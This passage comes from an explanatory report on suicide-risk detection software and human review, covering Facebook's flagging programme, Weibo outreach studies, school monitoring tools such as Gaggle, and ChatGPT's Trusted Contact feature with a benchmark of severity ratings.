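Facebook, now Meta, does not appear to have published what happened to the people it flagged. In Slashdot's *Is Facebook's Suicide-Prevention Tool Doing Any Good?*, Davis says that privacy rules prevent emergency responders from telling the company what they found. The 3,500 cases could have been mostly emergencies or mostly mistakes. *Facebook and Suicidal Behaviour*, a 2022 scoping review, concludes that only large, well-designed studies could establish whether such algorithms reduce suicides.

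A commentary in Fortune (2017) called for a controlled trial when the programme was new. It also raised the possibility that suicidal people might stop reaching out on social media for fear of discovery. If they did, the company would see fewer suicidal posts and could mistake this for success.

Facebook could hardly withhold emergency visits at random from people it believes are about to die, but it could test different helpline messages against each other, or show the usual message sooner to a random half of users with lower scores. It would still need a way to learn how the users in either test were doing months later.

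### Consent and outside review

Ian Barnett, a biostatistician, and John Torous, a psychiatrist, criticised the programme in a medical journal in 2019. According to CBS News, their main demand was that Facebook meet the standards of clinical research, including review by outside experts and informed consent. In a passage quoted by New Atlas, they argued that work on this scale suits public health departments better than a company with a duty to its shareholders.

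Mason Marks, a legal scholar, made a related complaint through Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2018). Hospitals also use software to predict suicide, but ethics boards review the research and the researchers publish their methods. Facebook keeps its methods and results confidential, and American health privacy law mostly doesn't apply to it. Halsband and Heinrichs add that Facebook has not published the criteria its reviewers use to decide whether someone is at risk.

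Barnett and Torous blamed many of the programme's errors on its use of data from the whole population, and suggested a separate model for each user. In The Regulatory Review's *Why Less Suicide Prediction on Social Media Is More* (2019), Marks objects that this would be more invasive and probably wouldn't work. Facebook would have to maintain a psychological profile of everyone, and the model would be useless for people who had posted too little to train it.

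A reply to Marks, also published by the Petrie-Flom Center, calls his position alarmist and rejects his view that Facebook should scan posts only if users opt in. An opt-in rule would probably exclude many of the people who most need help. In the Weibo study, about half of the people who completed a questionnaire had never sought help for their suicidal thoughts. This argument against asking for consent first doesn't rule out outside evaluation, and the same reply asks for data on actual suicides.

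Halsband and Heinrichs start from the duty to rescue. If Alice sees Bob standing outside the railing of a bridge, she should try to help him, because he is in serious danger, her help will probably work and the burden on her is small. They conclude that Facebook has no comparable duty, although companies can play a role in prevention if they respect users' autonomy. Alice can also see whether Bob climbs back, while Facebook can't know that its help will probably work without evidence on outcomes. When Facebook sends the police, most of the burden falls on the person it is trying to help.

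### A helpline message and a police visit

The usual reply to worries about false alarms is that a missed death is far worse. John Pestian, who studies suicide prediction at Cincinnati Children's Hospital, told Time that he would rather apologise for a wrong flag than tell parents that the software had missed their child. He made an exception for systems with a huge number of false positives.

As with Cerebral's threshold, the probability of danger needed to justify a response depends on the benefit of a correct response relative to the harm of a mistaken one. A helpline message does little harm to someone who was joking. If its benefit to a person in danger is 100 times that harm, it is worth sending whenever the probability of danger is above about 1%. The benefit may be modest, because most people ignore such messages. Samurai Labs, a company that looks for suicidal posts on Reddit and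 has a person decide whether to send a message, told Time that about 10% of recipients contacted a helpline. Some of them might have done so anyway. But a message that helps few people can still be worth sending if it does almost no harm to the others.

Jill Harkavy-Friedman of the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention warns that if the messages become too frequent, people may stop paying attention to them, including those who later need the help.

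A police visit can do much more harm. If its benefit to someone in danger is only five times the harm to someone who isn't, a visit is justified only when the probability that the person is in danger is above 17%. Pestian's comparison also assumes that acting on the flag would have prevented the death. If visits tend to leave people in danger worse off, sending the police isn't justified even when someone is certainly in danger.

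Most published evidence about visits after Facebook alerts is individual cases. The New York Times examined four police reports and found one in which an officer made a woman go to hospital for an assessment although she repeatedly denied intending to harm herself. Four reports are too few to show how often this happens, and her denial doesn't prove she was safe. *AI-based Suicide Alerts and Self-harm Surveillance* describes a visit to a young man in Mumbai after a Facebook alert, and notes that the police there can authorise psychiatric treatment without consent.

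*Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prevention* (Marks, 2019) lists further risks, including violent confrontations with the police, unnecessary confinement and an increase in suicide. The list does not measure how often these harms occur.

The evidence on forced hospitalisation is stronger, although it doesn't concern social media. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) studied people whom doctors in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, evaluated for involuntary commitment. Some doctors commit patients more readily than others, so in borderline cases the decision depends partly on which doctor is on duty. In those cases, hospitalisation nearly doubled the risk of death by suicide or overdose over the next three months. The result may not hold for people in obvious danger, whom almost any doctor would commit, but a person flagged for an ambiguous post could easily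 be a borderline case.

Human review is therefore much more valuable before a police visit than before a message, because a message sent in response to the office worker's joke would only irritate him for a moment, while a visit would bring two police officers.

### Messages to 12,486 Weibo users

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Proactive Suicide Prevention Online (PSPO)*, tested automatic messages without review beforehand. They searched the comments on one Weibo post, the suicide note of a young woman known as Zoufan, who died in 2012. By July 2018, the post had more than 1.3 million comments, many about the commenters' own wish to die.

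Five postgraduate psychology students labelled 27,007 comments from April 2017 and found signs of suicidal thoughts or behaviour in 10.3%, a far higher rate than among ordinary posts. Most of these comments expressed suicidal thoughts without a plan, but 134 indicated a recent attempt or a significant risk of one. The researchers used the labels to train a classifier on word patterns, a list of suicide-related terms, and linguistic signs of depression and personality.

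They then ran it on a year of new comments. Every user the software flagged got a private message with words of encouragement, hotline numbers, questionnaires and an offer to talk to a counsellor. People became involved only if the user wrote back.

| Stage, July 2017 to July 2018 | Number |
|---|---|
| Comments scored | 387,823 |
| Comments flagged | 24,727 |
| Users who received messages | 12,486 |
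| Users who completed the questionnaires or replied | 5,542 |
| Users who replied | 2,321 |
| Valid sets of questionnaire answers | 1,403 |

The paper gives conflicting figures for the classifier's accuracy. Its results table reports 85% precision and 85% recall for the full model, while the abstract gives 86% and 78%. Recall was probably lower in use, because the classifier flagged only 6.4% of the new comments. If the share of suicidal comments was still 10.3%, the classifier caught at most 62% of them, even if every flag was correct.

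Nobody checked a sample of the flags, but the questionnaires provide some reassurance about their accuracy. About 90% of the 1,403 people with valid answers reported thoughts of death or self-harm, half had at least a vague plan, and 39% had attempted suicide before. However, these respondents were only 11% of the people who received messages, and people flagged by mistake had less reason to answer, so the 90% does not measure the software's precision.

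For the same reason, the study doesn't show how welcome the messages were to everyone who received them. Liu and colleagues report that 69% of respondents found the approach acceptable, but they counted a neutral 4 on a seven-point scale as acceptance, and the average rating was 4.35. The 69% figure excludes people who were upset by a stranger's message and ignored it.

About 19% of the users who received messages wrote back. Twelve counsellors, with an average age of 23, answered them. The counsellors had three hours of training for the project and monthly supervision from psychiatrists and senior counsellors. Together they handled about 234 users a month, or roughly 20 each, and 97% of users were in contact for no more than five days. The counsellors mainly tried to persuade people to seek professional help, but the study doesn't report how many did.

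### Fewer words about death

Too few people completed the questionnaires for the researchers to repeat them a month later, so the researchers instead compared the language of 2,031 users in the month before counselling and the month after. Words related to death, such as "die" and "suicide", fell from 0.37% to 0.31% of all words. The share of words about the future rose slightly, though both figures round to 0.34%. Both changes were statistically significant.

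The study had no comparison group, so the counselling may not have caused either change. The software picked people just after they had written something suicidal, when many were probably at a low point. Some would have improved in the following month without any help. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, known as regression to the mean, and recommend a randomised trial.

The choice of users could also have produced the result. The comparison included only users who posted in the later month, so it excluded anyone who had died or left Weibo. Users who had just learned that strangers search their comments for signs of suicide may also have written less about death without feeling any better, a concern raised in the Fortune commentary.

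Even so, the study shows that software can find people who have not sought help and that some of them will talk to a counsellor. The study also had an ethics board's approval and published methods, neither of which Facebook's critics could get from the company.

### The Tree Hole volunteers

The Tree Hole network, founded in 2018 by Huang Zhisheng, a computer scientist in Amsterdam, uses software to search Weibo for people at risk of suicide. Volunteers in China contact them and, in urgent cases, alert relatives or the police. In 2019, the BBC reported that the volunteers said they had saved nearly 700 people in 18 months.

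The figure of 700 is the network's own count, and it doesn't measure how many of those people would otherwise have died. Liu and colleagues cite an estimate that suicide attempts outnumber deaths by 10 or 20 to one. If all 700 people had been about to attempt suicide and the volunteers had stopped every attempt, they would have prevented roughly 35 to 70 deaths. The number would be lower if some of the 700 would not have made an attempt, or if some made one later. Measuring how many deaths the volunteers prevented would require following everyone the software flagged, including the people they could not reach.

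## Monitoring of students' messages in American schools

Thousands of American school districts pay companies to scan what students write on school accounts and laptops for signs of self-harm or violence. School staff already know the students, unlike the counsellors who wrote to strangers on Weibo, and can call them out of class the same morning. They can also call parents or the police. Three widely used products, Gaggle, GoGuardian Beacon and Lightspeed Alert, differ in whether a company employee reads a flagged message before the school hears about it.

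### From a school laptop to a phone call

Suppose a student in a district that uses Gaggle is at home at 11 p.m. on a Friday and types "Three more hours of this and I'll kill myself" into a Google document. *Gaggle Safety Management System*, a guide for families from Lawrence Public Schools in Kansas, says that Gaggle monitors a student's school account wherever she logs in.

The software sends the sentence to Gaggle's safety team. According to Gaggle's *Student Trust and Privacy Center*, a second member of the team decides how urgent it is. If she finds it worrying but not urgent, the school's contacts get an email. If she sees an immediate threat, she phones them. If three attempts to reach them fail and a child's life seems to be in danger, Gaggle may ask the police for a wellness check.

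Outside school hours, the reviewer's choice between an email and a phone call matters a great deal, because an email might wait until Monday while a call could wake an administrator. In Gaggle (2021), a letter to American senators, a Denver official describes getting such calls at 2 a.m. on a Saturday. Gaggle says it responds to the most serious cases in around 15 minutes, but school staff must then find the student. The company also sells an optional night and weekend service, under which it notifies local authorities of imminent threats. A message that might bring a counsellor during the school day could therefore bring police at night, with the risks that police visits carry.

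GoGuardian Beacon sorts alerts into five phases. GoGuardian gives "I want to die" as an example of suicidal ideation, the phase below active planning. For an ideation alert, the school gets an email, and no company employee reads the student's message first. The email names the student but leaves out what the student wrote, so GoGuardian directs school staff to a page with the student's browsing history and screenshots. An alert sent on a Friday night may go unread until someone at the school next checks email. Company staff review only active planning alerts, and only for districts with the 24/7 service. GoGuardian's *Escalation Lists* explains that they then phone school employees according to a schedule.

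Lightspeed told Teen Vogue that it combines AI monitoring with trained "Safety Specialists" to reduce false alerts, but did not specify which alerts the specialists read. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, a study of 14 companies' websites, found that only six reported having a human review team. Two said their own staff responded to crises, which could include contacting the police.

### The figures from Lawrence, Kansas

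Lawrence began using Gaggle in November 2023. Three sets of figures have since become public.

| Period | Flagged by Gaggle | Alerts or items acted on | Urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First weeks, from 20 November 2023 | 408 | 188 alerts | 9 |
| November 2023 to July 2024 | 260,000 | 1,000 items acted on | 28 |
| A later count, covering ten months | not reported | more than 1,200 alerts | not reported |

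The first row comes from the Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students’ computer use has ‘inundated’ district*. The second comes from The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school board’s spyware renewal leaves student journalists’ concerns unresolved*, which reports figures from the superintendent, Anthony Lewis. The third comes from *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), an Associated Press investigation that used data from a public records request.

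The figures 408 and 260,000 can't be counts of the same thing, because at its rate in the first weeks, Gaggle would have flagged only a few thousand items by July. Perhaps the larger figure includes everything the software sent to Gaggle's reviewers. If so, the reviewers discarded nearly all of it, and the district acted on about one item in 260. No one knows how many of the discarded items came from students in trouble.

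School officials judged almost two-thirds of the 1,200 alerts to be non-issues, including more than 200 that came from homework. Precision was therefore a little over a third, even though a Gaggle reviewer had supposedly approved every alert. At Cerebral, specialists accepted two-thirds of unreviewed software flags. The comparison is rough, since Gaggle also looks for nudity, drugs and bullying, but it suggests that review by a stranger adds less than one might hope. A reviewer in another state can't know, as an English teacher would, that a class is studying *Romeo and Juliet*, a copy of which got one student called to the office.

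The workload surprised the district. Some staff on the contact lists had never heard of Gaggle when alerts began arriving, many outside school hours. The mental health teams had received no training. Lewis apologised to employees and said some notifications could wait until the next workday. Waiting is sensible for most of them, but the district explains in its reply to Budington, in *Gaggle audits by Kansas' USD 497*, that the non-urgent category also includes references to suicide without evidence of an imminent threat. If Gaggle's reviewer underestimates the danger, the student may not get help until the next workday.

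### What happened to the students

Administrators called in students from a photography class because Gaggle had supposedly detected nudity. The software had already deleted the pictures from their school accounts, but the students proved it wrong with copies they had saved elsewhere. The district then adjusted the settings. Another student, Natasha Torkzaban, told the Associated Press that Gaggle flagged her for editing a friend's college essay containing the words "mental health".

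In these cases the software acted on the file before anyone at the school had judged it. The same design can delay help. When student journalists tested the system, they found that a teacher never received an email from a student in crisis that used the word "suicide". Gaggle had diverted it to its reviewers, who passed it to administrators, and nobody told the student. She could reasonably have thought her teacher had read the message and ignored it. The school board later said this problem had been solved.

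Nine current and former students sued the Lawrence school district in federal court in August 2025, arguing that the monitoring violated their rights to free speech and freedom from unreasonable searches. They allege that one student had to describe every image in her art portfolio to administrators, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district sued in federal court*. The district had agreed in 2024 to exempt student journalists from the monitoring, but the plaintiffs say it never honoured the agreement.

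The district argues that a federal law, the Children's Internet Protection Act, permitted the monitoring and may even have required it, according to the Lawrence Journal-World. The district also argued that part of the case should end because it had replaced Gaggle with a similar product, ManagedMethods. It made that change without an announcement or a board vote. A district team now manages the alerts.

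In April 2026, Judge Kathryn Vratil rejected the argument about the switch and let the constitutional claims against the district continue. The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs* reports that she dismissed the claims against the school board and two administrators, as well as the claims of students who had graduated and were no longer under surveillance. She later found that the district had not acted in good faith when it delayed releasing public records, and ordered it to pay more than $113,000 in legal fees. *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (Schneider, 2026) gives January 2027 as the date of the jury trial. No court has yet decided whether the monitoring is lawful.

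### Jokes, secrets and involuntary examinations

A mistake can have much more serious consequences than a visit to the principal. In 2023, classmates of a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee teased her about her tan and called her Mexican, although she isn't. When a friend asked about her plans for Thursday, she replied in a school chat with a joke about killing Mexicans. Gaggle's software flagged the message, and police arrested her that morning. According to her family, officers strip-searched her and she spent the night in a cell. A court ordered eight weeks of house arrest.

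A Tennessee law passed that year required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. Gaggle's chief executive told Lurye that the school had misused the product and should have treated the joke as a teachable moment. But a company that sends alerts to Tennessee schools can foresee that some will call the police. A reviewer who reads the teasing along with the reply can recognize the joke, but can't stop a school from calling the police after the alert is sent.

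In Polk County, Florida, the school safety programme received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years. These led to 72 cases of involuntary hospitalisation under a state law on mental health examinations, or about one for every seven alerts. Some of those students may have been in great danger, but no published figures show how they fared. A lawyer quoted by Lurye says many children remember such examinations as traumatic.

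Even a correct alert harms some students, and a count of false alarms would not include that harm. A girl might write to a friend that she is gay and would rather die than tell her parents. The message deserves attention, but the staff who respond learn that she is gay, and her parents may learn it too. Kansas requires a parent's consent before a school gives a mental health evaluation. One Lawrence board member said that staff therefore couldn't do much about a flag for suicidal thoughts until they had spoken to the parents. A careful counsellor who noticed the problem in time could discuss the danger with the parents without disclosing the girl's sexuality.

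The Lawrence district could not say whether the products flag LGBTQ students more often than others. When William Budington requested its records in 2024, it had no audits of the software's bias or effectiveness and no record of investigating reports of bias. Gaggle declined to answer his questions fully, citing its intellectual property.

### Why administrators keep the systems

Lewis said Gaggle had saved students' lives, and in July 2024 the school board voted six to one to renew the contract for about $53,000, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school board approves renewal of Gaggle software* (2024). One member stressed that the software might also catch plans for violence. Another, Shannon Kimball, pointed out in The Budget (2024), the high school's student newspaper, that the district had searched accounts before it used Gaggle. She thought the new process was probably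 better than having an individual employee search accounts case by case.

The district's previous keyword filter does look worse than Gaggle. The two ran side by side during Gaggle's first weeks, and the old filter produced 546,572 detections, which would take about 900 hours to read at six seconds each. Gaggle sent the district 188 alerts over the same period. A district spokesperson said the old filter couldn't judge context, so most of its detections were false. For a school that already has a filter and feels obliged to respond to what the filter finds, Gaggle could reduce both intrusion and work. But nobody has checked how many messages of real concern each system missed.

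Some staff also see a use for false alarms. In one year, Gaggle issued alerts about nearly 2,200 students in Vancouver, Washington, about a tenth of the district's enrolment. A counsellor there says in Value the Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence* that an alert gives her a chance to meet students she doesn't know. That may work better when a friendly counsellor calls a student in over a short story than when a security officer escorts the student to the office, as happened in Lawrence.

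Barbara Tholen, who advises The Budget, told the board that students had come to see administrators as spies and that open communication saves lives. Torkzaban said some classmates did not report alarming messages because they assumed the school could already see them. Gaggle doesn't monitor personal phones, so the school might never find out about messages sent on them.

### What a "life saved" means

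Independent evidence of benefit is scarce. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (2024), by researchers at the American institute RAND, draws on interviews with dozens of school staff, parents and others to examine how schools use these programmes and what people think of them. According to K-12 Dive's summary, the report describes monitoring as a potentially useful way to prevent suicide, but interviewees worried about privacy, accuracy and a lack of oversight. The researchers sounded more pessimistic in an essay for Time, writing that monitoring might create more problems than it solves. Interviews can show whether staff find alerts useful, but they cannot measure whether monitoring reduces student deaths.

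One of the researchers, Benjamin Boudreaux, told the Associated Press that more alerts won't improve suicide prevention if a school has too few counsellors. The Independent, which carried the report, adds that no independent study has shown that the technology measurably lowers student suicide rates or violence.

The peer-reviewed study *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors* used data from Bark, another monitoring company, to examine which online experiences tend to precede suicide-related behaviour. The findings could help a company decide what to look for, but the study did not test whether responding to an alert prevents harm.

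The companies' claims are much bolder. Gaggle said it had saved 1,408 lives in a single year. Education Week (2021) explains that the company counted reports from districts, flagged messages containing a "clear and definitive" suicide plan, or both. As with the Tree Hole network's count on Weibo, many of these people might have survived anyway, so an estimate of lives saved has to compare the risk of death with and without an alert:

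lives saved = students flagged × (risk of death without the alert − risk of death with it)

Nobody has measured what share of the 1,408 would have died without an alert, or what share died despite one. If, for illustration, those shares were 3% and 1%, Gaggle saved 28 lives. That would be a great achievement, but it is one-fiftieth of the number claimed. The figure could be lower still, or negative, if being reported made some students worse off.

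Gaggle also cites an EdWeek survey of 723 school and district leaders and 209 Gaggle customers. Users of safety platforms estimated that the software had prevented a median of one suicide for every 200 students over two years. This can't be right as a general rate. In a district of 100,000 students, it would mean 500 suicides prevented in two years, yet Polk County, which is larger than that, reported fewer than 500 alerts of all kinds in four years. The respondents probably counted every frightening message as a prevented suicide if the student turned out to be safe.

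A proper comparison would need many students because suicide is rare. Suppose 8 in 100,000 students die by suicide each year and monitoring prevents a fifth of those deaths. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 4.4 million student-years with monitoring and as many without, or more if suicide rates vary a lot between districts. No single district has enough students, but Bark's customers together did, since its tools covered more than 5 million children in over 2,600 districts when the study of its data appeared. If a random half of those districts had started monitoring two years after the others, comparing deaths in the two groups might have shown whether the alerts save lives.

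## ChatGPT: human review before a trusted contact is alerted

Unlike students, adults who use ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, can choose which adult hears about a worrying message. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), published on 7 May, describes an optional feature that may notify a friend or relative if a user seems to be in danger of suicide. Software can warn the user on its own, but a person has to approve any message to the friend or relative.

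### From the settings page to a notice

In ChatGPT's settings, a user can name one trusted contact, who must be at least 18, or 19 in South Korea. The contact receives an invitation that explains the role and has a week to accept it. If the contact declines or doesn't answer, the feature stays off until the user finds someone who accepts.

Months later, she types "Three more hours of this and I'll kill myself." If OpenAI's monitoring software detects a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells her that it may notify her brother. It encourages her to contact him herself and suggests ways to start the conversation. A member of a small, specially trained team then reviews the case. OpenAI aims to complete these reviews in under an hour. If the reviewer thinks there may be a serious concern, her brother gets a short notice by email, text message or in the app.

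The notice tells the trusted contact that the user discussed suicide in a potentially worrying way and asks him to check in with her. It contains no transcript or details of the chat. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises him to find a private moment and ask her plainly whether she is thinking of ending her life. If he can't reach her, he could try someone else who might be able to check on her. If he thinks she is in immediate danger, he should call emergency services.

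The reviewer can read what the user wrote but has never met her. Her brother, who is her trusted contact, may know that she jokes about suicide every time she does her taxes, but he doesn't know that she typed that joke here. The sample notice on OpenAI's help page also doesn't indicate how urgent the case is, so he can't tell a misunderstood joke from a plan for that night until he talks to her.

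### A warning from software and a notice from a person

A person reviews the case before the notice goes to her brother, but not before the warning goes to her. If she was joking, she still sees the warning, and the reviewer can only stop the notice to her brother.

The warning may help even if no reviewer approves a notice, because it could prompt her to call her brother. But it could also lead her to choose vaguer words next time, or she might stop mentioning suicide to ChatGPT. If a reviewer wrongly dismisses her case, she may believe that her brother knows and take his silence for indifference.

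According to OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, a conversation goes to human review for this feature only if the user gets the warning. Users therefore know when a stranger may read what they wrote. But this also makes it hard to count the cases the software misses, because OpenAI could probably read a random sample of unflagged conversations only from users who volunteered.

### Parents, police and the policy of August 2025

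Before OpenAI introduced these alerts, it used human review mainly to protect people other than the user. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), the company sent conversations to a small team if the user seemed to be planning to harm others. The team could ban the account, and the company might refer an imminent threat of serious physical harm to the police.

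OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, because it considered conversations with ChatGPT uniquely private. It trained ChatGPT to direct suicidal users to professional help, such as the 988 crisis line in the United States. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) contrasts this with a human therapist's duty to report a client who is a danger to herself. The week before the article appeared, the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself sued OpenAI.

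In September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced parental controls. Parents whose accounts are linked to their teenager's can receive an alert if the teenager shows signs of acute distress. ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns* reports that parents do not get full transcripts. Trusted Contact extends this kind of alert to adult users.

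An adult can choose a contact who is likely to respond well, but a teenager's alert goes to a parent. A school alert might reveal the sexuality of the girl who would rather die than tell her parents she is gay. An alert without a transcript would not, but it could still lead her parents to ask the question she fears. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was exploring whether teenagers could name an emergency contact themselves, with parental oversight.

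### How many reviewers it would take

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk* gives a figure of 800 million weekly users, which would make that 1.2 million people. NPR used OpenAI's data to estimate that more than a million users a week discuss suicide and self-harm. The number who mention suicide at all is probably higher, because OpenAI counted only explicit signs of planning or intent.

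If reviewers spent five minutes on each of a million cases a week, they would need about 83,000 hours, or 2,100 people working full-time. To meet the one-hour aim, about 500 of them would have to be on duty at all times, handling about 6,000 cases an hour. They would also spend their whole working day reading about suicide, and the survey of content moderators found the most distress among those who saw disturbing material daily.

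Human review is manageable because the feature is opt-in. OpenAI has not said how many people have a trusted contact, but suppose 1% of users do, or 8 million. If they resemble other users, 12,000 of them show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. If the software flagged all of these users and no one else, reviewing their cases at five minutes each would take 1,000 hours a week, or 25 full-time reviewers.

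Real software also flags people who are writing a novel or mourning a friend, and OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives. The table applies two hypothetical thresholds to these 8 million people. It assumes that each flagged user gets one five-minute review and that reviewers are right 90% of the time.

| Weekly result | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
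| Recall and specificity of the software | 90% and 99% | 60% and 99.9% |
| Users warned | 90,700 | 15,200 |
| Warned without explicit signs | 79,900 | 8,000 |
| Full-time reviewers needed | 189 | 32 |
| Contacts notified correctly | 9,720 | 6,480 |
| Contacts notified by mistake | 8,000 | 800 |
| People with explicit signs whose contact hears nothing | 2,280 | 5,520 |

At the stricter threshold, just over half of the warnings are wrong, but because of human review, only 11% of the notices are. The stricter threshold also cuts the number of reviewers by more than four-fifths, but misses 3,240 more people. OpenAI has not published its threshold. The actual workload could be higher than in the table, because one person may have several worrying conversations in a week.

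Enrolment matters more here than accuracy. At 1% enrolment, OpenAI could notify the contacts of at most 12,000 people, even if its software and reviewers made no errors. If it doubled enrolment to 2% and kept the stricter threshold with all its errors, it would correctly notify the contacts of 12,960.

### Whom the feature leaves out

People who never open the settings page may not know the feature exists. In September 2026, an NPR reporter found that she, her editor and several other users she asked had never received a message about Trusted Contact. A colleague then set up a new account, and the app did not mention the feature during registration. When they asked about it by voice, ChatGPT first suggested they were thinking of another app. It then confirmed that the feature existed and said it worked only for people who had set it up in advance.

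The test was small and partly used voice chat, where OpenAI says the feature isn't available yet. A typed question might have received a better answer. But registration doesn't mention the feature, which is a problem for anyone who doesn't already know to look for it. An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR that adoption had been good, without giving numbers. She also said ChatGPT may suggest the feature to someone who types about suicidal thoughts and seems very distressed.

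A suggestion at that point may come too late, because the contact has a week to accept and the user isn't covered until the contact accepts. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that the company should ideally offer the feature to all users before they are in an emergency.

The feature is also unavailable in ChatGPT's shared workspaces for businesses and schools. If an office worker has named a trusted contact on her personal account, that person wouldn't be alerted about something she typed in her employer's ChatGPT workspace. People with nobody to name can't use the feature, although they may be among those who most need someone to check on them.

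Clinicians gave NPR reasons to think the feature would help and reasons to doubt it. Psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who runs a suicide prevention charity, found the steps simple but thought they might be harder for someone who was very upset. In focus groups held by her organisation, people who had suicidal thoughts or had survived attempts wanted to be able to choose someone while they were thinking clearly, for times when their thoughts became overwhelming.

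These people already attended support groups, so they may be unusually willing to involve others. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist at the University of Alabama, pointed out that people who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden, so they may hesitate to give a friend another reason to worry. A therapist can work through that belief with a patient and help choose a suitable contact, which Lockman doubted a chatbot could do. She thought connecting people with others was good in theory, but wanted to see research before believing that the feature saved lives.

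### Telling a passing thought from a plan

A reviewer with a long queue needs to know which cases are most urgent. OpenAI said in August 2025 that ChatGPT had sometimes shown content it should have blocked, usually because a classifier had underestimated how serious the content was. A later test of the company's public moderation tool, which other developers use to screen messages, found that the tool overestimated how serious content was.

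Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026), in *Beyond the Flag*, collected 516 posts from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people in crisis. Kim, a psychiatrist, sorted the posts into four levels:

| Level | What the post contains | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | A mention of suicide without a clear sign that the author is at risk | 127 |
| Ideation | Hopelessness or a wish not to exist, without a plan | 54 |
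| Behavior | Thoughts about a method, access to means, or urgency | 123 |
| Attempt | A past or current attempt, a goodbye, or an immediate plan | 212 |

Two other psychiatrists independently rated 20 of the posts, and the three psychiatrists' ratings of a post never differed by more than one level. The researchers converted the moderation tool's self-harm scores into the same four levels. They also gave several language models a prompt, written by Kim, that defined each level and explained what a clinician would look for.

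The next table shows some of the results. Macro F1 is the average of the F-scores for the four levels, each with equal weight. The last column gives the F-score for separating the two higher levels from the two lower ones. The first row, calculated from the number of posts at each level, shows how a program would score if it put every post in the top level.

| Method | Correct level | Macro F1 | Higher or lower severity |
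|---|---|---|---|
| Every post rated Attempt | 41% | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool (weighted scores) | 49% | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| Simple word-based model trained on the posts | 57% | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o with the clinical prompt | 51% | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 with the clinical prompt | 59% | 0.56 | 0.84 |

The moderation tool's score of 0.86 is not much better than the 0.79 for rating every post as an emergency. The tool put 69 of the 123 Behavior posts and 21 of the 54 Ideation posts in the top level. A reviewer who started with the posts it rated most severe would find many less urgent ones among them. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, was better at telling the levels apart, and most of its mistakes were off by only one level.

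But a language model can also rate posts too low. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash put only 94 of the 212 Attempt posts in the top level, even though the researchers had told it to choose the higher level when in doubt. If reviewers read only the top level, they would miss the other 118. Using such ratings to set the reading order would be safer than using them to exclude cases from review.

Asking Claude Haiku 4.5 to reason before answering made it worse on the Reddit posts, where its macro F1 fell to 0.44, but better on a second set of 405 single sentences written by a clinician. On the sentences, the moderation tool's F-score for separating higher from lower severity was 0.40–0.43. Krishnan and colleagues attribute this to the tool rating mild statements too high. But rating all 405 sentences as severe would have scored 0.50, so the tool must also have missed more than 20 of the 135 severe ones.

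Kim wrote the definitions, the prompt and the labels, so language models that followed his prompt had an advantage over the moderation tool, which was designed for a different task. He wrote the prompt before labelling any posts, but that doesn't remove the advantage. The researchers also set the tool's cut-off points by hand, and better ones might have improved its results.

The test also doesn't show how well ChatGPT's own warnings work, since OpenAI may use different software for them. Every post came from a forum about suicide, so the study can't measure how many false alarms a system would raise among ordinary conversations. The labels are a psychiatrist's judgements of single posts and don't show what happened to the people who wrote them.

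Rating severity would at least be cheap, since Claude Haiku 4.5 cost about $1.05 per 1,000 posts, or about $1,050 per million. Rating long conversations would cost more, but still far less than paying people to read for 83,000 hours.

### Helplines without human review and California's law

A chatbot can show a helpline number without waiting for a reviewer. ChatGPT does this whether or not the user has a trusted contact, and Meta's chatbots also refer people to helplines. Showing the number to someone who doesn't need it does little harm, but it doesn't alert anyone else when a user is in danger, and it doesn't help users who ignore it.

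In February 2026, Meta announced that Instagram would alert parents about repeated searches, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI to alert 'Trusted Contact' if it detects potential self-harm risk*. These alerts go further because they involve another person. Software can count searches more easily than it can judge intent in a conversation. But this approach could flag a student researching an essay and would miss a teenager who tells a chatbot about a plan but never searches.

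California's Senate Bill 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Krishnan and colleagues, it requires operators of companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services and to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". From July 2027, operators must also report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

An operator could meet these requirements with software that detects suicidal thoughts and displays a helpline number, without a person reading the conversation or contacting anyone. Krishnan and colleagues argue that such laws are turning the distinction between passive distress and active planning into a legal requirement. The wording they quote doesn't require that distinction, because a company could measure whether suicidal thoughts are present without grading their severity.

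### What OpenAI has not published

OpenAI has not published how many conversations its software flags for trusted contacts, what share of those flags reviewers approve, or how often two reviewers agree about the same conversation. It also hasn't reported how often reviewers finish within its goal of one hour, which is much longer than Cerebral's typical ten minutes.

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that clinicians agreed with each other 71–77% of the time when judging whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable. These figures are not evidence about the reviews described here, because the clinicians were not judging whether a user was in enough danger for someone to notify a friend.

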